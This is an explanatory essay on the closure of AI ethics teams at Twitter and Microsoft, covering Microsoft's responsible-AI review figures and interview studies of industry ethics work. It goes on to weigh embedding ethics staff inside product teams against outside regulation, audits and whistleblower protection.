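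Some of this resembles the old team's work. The Office of Responsible AI now runs a programme that drafts early guidance on new capabilities before formal policy exists, much as Ethics and Society wrote rules where there were none. Individual products also get attention during design. The developers of Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, brought in accessibility staff early, had more than 250 clinicians help evaluate it, and designed it to ask about missing details, such as a recent long flight when a user mentions calf pain. So parts of the team's role survived or returned, though the transparency reports can't show how many products get such attention.

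### What the review counts can show

Microsoft's reports give more detail about reviews than about staff. Employees must send an AI project for a sensitive-use review if it could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The office received 300 such cases in 2023 and more than 450 in the year to June 2026. Generative AI products go through a separate check before release. That process handled more than 1,300 cases in 2024 and nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026.

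The totals show that product teams use the review process and that its workload has grown quickly. They are little guide to how thorough the reviews are, because a quick check of a minor feature and months of testing can each count as one review. Employees now answer a short set of factual questions, and software uses the answers to direct them to the relevant requirements. This may free experts to concentrate on difficult cases.

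Microsoft gave no staff count in the 2026 report, so readers can't compare the growing workload with the number of people who handle it. It also didn't say how many launches its reviewers had stopped, delayed or changed. Microsoft used the same figure, nearly 2,500, for reviews, releases and cases that teams submitted, so it is unclear what was counted. If all were releases, reviewers stopped none of them, but submissions could include products that never reached customers.

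A refusal rate would help, but a low rate could mean either that reviewers approve almost everything or that product teams fix problems before they apply. The share of products that changed after review, with a description of the changes, would be more informative.

The case studies provide some of that information. In the 2025 report, Microsoft described tests of Phi-4, a small AI model that accepts speech. The model guessed sensitive traits, such as a speaker's personality or country of origin, in 27% of test prompts. After its developers added an instruction not to, the rate fell to 0.4%. For Copilot's voice feature, the product team built a check that blocks speech that differs too much from the voices on offer, so that the software cannot mimic a real person. These improvements show that the process can change a product, but Microsoft chose the examples, and all of them ended in a release.

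### The GPT-4 test in India

Review totals also leave out products that were not reviewed. The Indian news outlet Madhyamam summarised a *New Yorker* investigation into one such case. Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without clearance from a safety board that it had set up with OpenAI to examine systems before release. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw first told the *New York Times* that the tests had not involved GPT-4, but after the *New Yorker* published its investigation, the company confirmed that they had.

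Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, gave a similar account as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She testified that Microsoft had deployed the model before the board evaluated it, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think the model had posed a huge risk, but she said companies should "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" and follow their safety processes reliably.

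The test shows that Microsoft was willing to skip a formal safety check to try out an OpenAI model, which fits Montgomery's account of the pressure from above. It took place before GPT-4's public release in March 2023, the month Microsoft closed Ethics and Society, so it can't show what the closure changed. The company's false denial is a reason to want more detail about its other assurances, including the unspecified changes to Bing Image Creator.

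## What ethics scholars concluded, and how far the evidence supports them

Scholars of AI ethics mostly regretted the cuts but disagreed about how much the field had lost. Kate Starbird, who studies online disinformation at the University of Washington, called META's closure a tragedy. Ali Alkhatib, then head of a data ethics centre at the University of San Francisco, told WIRED that few corporate ethics teams were worth taking seriously. He made an exception for META, whose work he taught in his classes, because he thought the team dealt with the public and academics "with substantial credibility". Futurism's *Shooting Feet* repeated this reason.

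If Alkhatib was right about most teams, the public lost little when they closed. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) describe an older and harsher criticism by Thao Phan and others, who argue that companies bring ethics in-house to "tame" it and protect their reputations, which would mean that a company closing its ethics team is only ending a pretense.

Mark Riedl, who teaches AI at Georgia Tech, said outsiders could not easily judge the META team's effect inside Twitter. Other researchers could check the team's published audits, and Twitter did drop the cropping model, but nobody outside the company could count the recommendations it had refused. Researchers therefore had to ask the people who worked in ethics teams what those teams had achieved.

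### Two interview studies from the time of the cuts

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Four worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at industry talks, conferences and webinars in 2022.

For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI ethics at eight companies. The interviews ran from February to July 2023, starting three months after Twitter closed META, and Microsoft closed its team during that period. Some interviewees had lost their jobs before the interview, and others lost them afterwards.

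Both groups of researchers used the idea of decoupling, a term from organisational research for having formal policies that do not shape decisions. The standard example is a head teacher who announces a reform but seldom visits classrooms to see whether anyone follows it. In a subtler form, staff follow the policy but it has little effect on the problem it was meant to solve. Ali and colleagues thought AI ethics was especially prone to this because its results are hard to measure. Unlike ethics washing, decoupling does not require an intent to deceive.

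In the first study, product teams were mostly friendly to ethics staff, but company leaders had not given those staff the authority to require changes. They had to persuade people instead, so Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs." One staff member avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help engineers make a better product. Another found out who had influence on a team before presenting any results. Because these tactics sometimes worked, the researchers thought the charge of ethics washing was too simple. But whether a team fixed a problem or ignored it could depend on who worked there.

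Launch dates often left no time for changes. Companies also judged staff by revenue and user numbers, which put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to slow a product down. A former intern said his group had to show that a company would lose more money without a safeguard than with it, and he never saw evidence that strong. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that persuasion depended on; the intern had three bosses in three months.

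Ethics staff bore much of the risk themselves. One man had started the AI ethics work at his company but left because he expected to find a serious problem near a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection. Interviewees said people from marginalised groups felt this pressure most, and many mentioned Gebru's exit from Google.

Ahlawat and colleagues found more formal procedures than Ali and colleagues had found, but staff had similarly little power. They could measure a problem fairly freely because measurement did not interfere with anyone's plans. They succeeded in fixing one mainly when they could present it as a legal risk, a fault in the product or a public relations crisis. The researchers call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the software industry's "minimum viable product", a first version with just enough features to release. One product manager said that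 if fairness work carried no legal risk and clearly hurt the product, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

Like the two studies from before the cuts, these are small, rely on what staff said and did not measure whether products became less harmful. Many of the more than 150 people Ali and colleagues contacted also declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. People with a grievance may have been keener to talk, but those with most to fear may have stayed silent, so it isn't clear which way the samples are biased.

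Later research makes it less likely that the people in the two studies were unusual. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry staff from 2019 to August 2025. More than 120 of them, both early and recent, reported that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development.

The review also found progress. Early studies described individual volunteers who tested for bias when they could, whereas studies since 2023 describe dedicated jobs and regular procedures. One researcher interviewed 26 people in 2020 and again in 2023, after the cuts at Twitter and Microsoft, and they thought AI ethics had become more important. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which benefits from reports of progress, but they write just as directly about understaffed teams and burnout.

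Reviewing many studies together does not correct for weaknesses they share. Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two included controlled experiments. Most of the papers were about older kinds of machine learning, not the generative AI that companies were competing to release in 2023.

### Dependence on executives

Chowdhury, whose team lasted about a week under Twitter's new owner, drew a broad lesson from her time at the company in an essay for *The Atlantic*. In the Berkman Klein Center's extract, *I Watched Elon Musk Kill Twitter’s Culture From the Inside* (2023), she says she saw "the harms that can flow from unchecked power in tech", though she thought it was not too late to change course.

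Others attributed the closure mainly to Musk. Kirsten Martin, who directs a technology ethics centre at Notre Dame, told TechPoint that it was unsurprising, since Musk had bought Twitter to end its content moderation policies. Her explanation fits the cuts to Twitter's policy staff better than the loss of the META team, which did not moderate content. Triveni Gandhi, who leads responsible AI work at the software company Dataiku, also blamed the attitude of Twitter's new leaders. She told VentureBeat that other companies would see the public reaction and avoid the same mistake, and that her clients had resolved to do better.

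Gandhi's clients may have done so, although Dataiku sells AI software to them and had reason to be optimistic. The largest technology companies still made cuts. Within five months, Microsoft had closed Ethics and Society and Amazon had laid off the ethical AI unit at Twitch, its streaming service. Startup Daily's *Not responsible* reported that Meta later disbanded its Responsible AI team. OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team in February 2026.

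The interviews support the view that these teams are fragile no matter who owns the company. One person interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues said a team's work "really can be wiped out overnight". In a downturn, companies looked for teams that cost money and earned none. Even the surviving teams lost influence, because product teams under pressure stopped cooperating with them.

But in-house ethics functions as a whole are less fragile than specialist teams. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, and Deng and colleagues found that dedicated jobs became more common across the industry. Ahlawat and colleagues also met people whose companies had set up entire teams to document AI models or make advertising fairer, because laws required it or soon might. An executive who closes such a team has to find another way to comply.

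### Cuts during a race to launch

In March 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that several large technology companies had laid off responsible AI staff. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told the newspaper that the number of people losing their jobs was shocking when "you need more of those teams than ever". He had once worked on ethics and policy at Google's DeepMind. Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns* also quoted Josh Simons, a former AI ethics researcher at Facebook. He called the teams "among the only internal bastions" for people affected by AI, and said abolishing them left algorithms "at the mercy of advertising imperatives".

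Strait's point about timing fits Microsoft better than Twitter. Microsoft cut Ethics and Society while hurrying to put OpenAI's models into its products. Twitter closed META almost four weeks before ChatGPT came out and had no similar product to launch. Simons's point about advertising fits Twitter better, because META studied the feed that kept people looking at Twitter's advertisements.

The companies replied that they had not abandoned the work. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) quoted a Google spokesperson who called the report inaccurate and said the company was still investing in its teams. Meta said that most members of its disbanded Responsible Innovation team now worked directly with product teams. Information Age put the number of responsible AI staff affected across the industry in the dozens, out of tens of thousands of layoffs, but those dozens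 could still be a large share of the specialists.

Ahlawat and colleagues conducted their interviews during this rush. Some interviewees said their companies were adding generative AI to products without a matching investment in ethics, and one said product teams sometimes kept release dates secret. Another joined a major launch three months before release and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." That person's company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. Two interviewees said their companies had known before launch about some faults that later made the news.

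Some interviewees did not object to the speed, because they thought companies could not foresee every problem and had to learn from how people used a product. One agreed with the decision to market a new system as experimental, because the public would then expect mistakes. Several had found that a crisis temporarily gave them unusual power over a product, so pressure can sometimes strengthen an ethics team.

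Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, names what Strait feared. In "ethics suppression", a company keeps its ethics bodies, but they lose influence over decisions as competition grows. Unlike ethics washing, this can happen even if the company was sincere when it set them up. The idea fits Montgomery's explanation of the 2022 reorganisation well.

Frimpong's study is weaker as evidence that competition was the cause. It covers Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, which Frimpong chose partly because all four faced strong competition and had public disputes over AI. It doesn't compare them with companies under less pressure. Frimpong also worked alone, using public documents, and acknowledges that conflict was less visible at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI.

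### Rules and the people who apply them

Microsoft defended its cuts partly by pointing to the rules and reviews that remained. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, asked Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, how well these would hold up. Bryson had visited Microsoft several years earlier and believed it sincerely wanted to behave well, but she thought its approach was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra central team.

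Ali and colleagues found an example of the problem she had in mind. When ethics staff gave engineers software that measured how well a model worked for different groups, the engineers asked what score they needed, perhaps 80% or 85%. Often neither the law nor research set a required score, so someone had to think about what fairness meant for that product. In Deng and colleagues' review, more than 100 papers reported that guidance and tools were too general for people's actual work. In one of those papers, staff ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the results to argue that their model was fair.

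Adam Shostack, a security specialist who used to work at Microsoft, suggested that the ethics teams' own methods were part of the problem. In Shostack + Friends' *Layoffs in Responsible AI Teams*, he recalled asking Michael Howard of Microsoft, about 20 years earlier, why the company did not require staff to review each other's code. As Shostack remembered it, Howard said such reviews did not scale. Software developers work through bugs and other defined tasks, and Shostack thought advice to "stop and reflect" did not fit that system. He wanted ethics specialists to define the faults in an AI model that should stop a release.

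A director at a large technology company similarly told Ali and colleagues that he had never consulted the company's fairness team, and that a small team could not keep auditing every product. He also said that ethical problems rarely surfaced, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. He was right about the workload, but that does not mean his products needed no specialist attention.

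Many ethics staff had already reached Shostack's conclusion about scale. Ahlawat and colleagues describe teams that tried a fairness measure on one product and then built it into the software that engineers across the company used to test changes. Engineers could then see fairness and business results together. This spread the measurements, but one interviewee said that "having people take action on it is another" matter. New products also raised problems that existing tools did not cover, so specialists still had to examine some cases individually.

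Shostack's argument is therefore a good reason to automate routine checks and keep specialists for hard cases. It doesn't justify doing without specialists, and he didn't claim that it did. He offered it as a theory about the layoffs, with no evidence that Microsoft or any other company had closed a team because its work didn't scale.

### What the interviews imply for embedding

The interviews partly support Crampton's argument that responsibility should sit throughout the company. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff inside product or engineering groups learned more about upcoming products and could plan their work better. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed had their best experiences when they joined a project at the idea stage. When a product team consulted them just before launch, any serious recommendation caused a scramble.

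Embedded staff still need someone to back them. Product managers control the time and money for a fairness test, and they have little reason to delay a launch if the company promotes people for launching products. Embedding may make it riskier to object if the person who objects reports to the manager whose launch would be delayed.

Embedding also depends on people who never chose to work on ethics. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) uses the term "non-champions" for staff who meet ethical problems in their ordinary work but have no particular wish to lead on them. Most earlier research was about enthusiasts, so it is unclear whether the support that helps them would also help non-champions.

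A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies with stronger requirements, where product teams had to complete an impact assessment at the start and a committee had to approve sensitive uses. Staff generally liked this because it brought in experts whether or not the product team was interested. Deng and colleagues likewise recommend building ethics into ordinary development and giving named people responsibility, dedicated staff and a way to escalate concerns.

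Microsoft formally has much of this, so the interviews don't show that its choice was wrong. They suggest that embedding ethics staff will work badly if the central office cannot overrule a product team or nobody has time to help with cases the rules don't settle. None of the researchers compared the products of companies that embedded their ethics staff with those of companies that kept a specialist team.

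### The case for outside accountability

Many critics concluded that companies could not be left to supervise themselves. The DAIR Institute, which Gebru founded after leaving Google, argued this in spring 2023 in response to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In the passage Shostack quoted, the institute wanted regulation to make companies disclose their training data and model designs. It also wanted builders held responsible for what their products produce.

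The interviews offer good evidence that law can change what happens inside a company. Ahlawat and colleagues found that citing legal risk persuaded product teams more reliably than any other argument. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, it would "override any amount of executive disgruntlement". Deng and colleagues found that companies began to hire and write policies when they merely expected a law. Ali and colleagues' interviewees wanted legal standards because they were tired of deciding alone what counted as fair.

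Law can also narrow ethics work. Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees had once worked on explaining AI systems to users or giving users more control, but had moved to legal compliance. One said the team was now doing right by the company "and not for the people who are actually going to be using these products". Some of Ali and colleagues' interviewees feared one-size-fits-all rules, such as requiring every platform to collect demographic data about its users. Shostack said that regulation mainly affects companies that already try to behave ethically.

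A vague law may also let companies decide what it requires. European privacy law, for example, lets companies process personal data for their "legitimate interests" but does little to define them. Ahlawat and colleagues draw on research into American discrimination law and privacy law, where companies set up offices and procedures that courts came to treat as signs of compliance. An AI law that only required companies to have an ethics process could produce the same decoupling the interviewees described. To avoid this, Ahlawat and colleagues want specific standards for accuracy and fairness in sensitive fields, with real penalties.

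They also want independent auditors and researchers to have access to companies' data and models. Independence is difficult to arrange because, as Deng and colleagues point out, a company that pays for an evaluation also chooses what the evaluators examine and on what terms. Companies can also ignore auditors, and Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. Outside audits would therefore need legal force to avoid the main weakness of the internal teams.

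Ali and colleagues also called for whistleblower protection, so that staff could warn the public without losing their jobs. Deng and colleagues found similar proposals in two papers from 2024, but thought it was still unclear how charities, journalists or other outsiders could best support people who came forward. Such protection only helps if a company employs people who can recognise a harmful product, and it will probably have fewer of them after it closes its ethics team.
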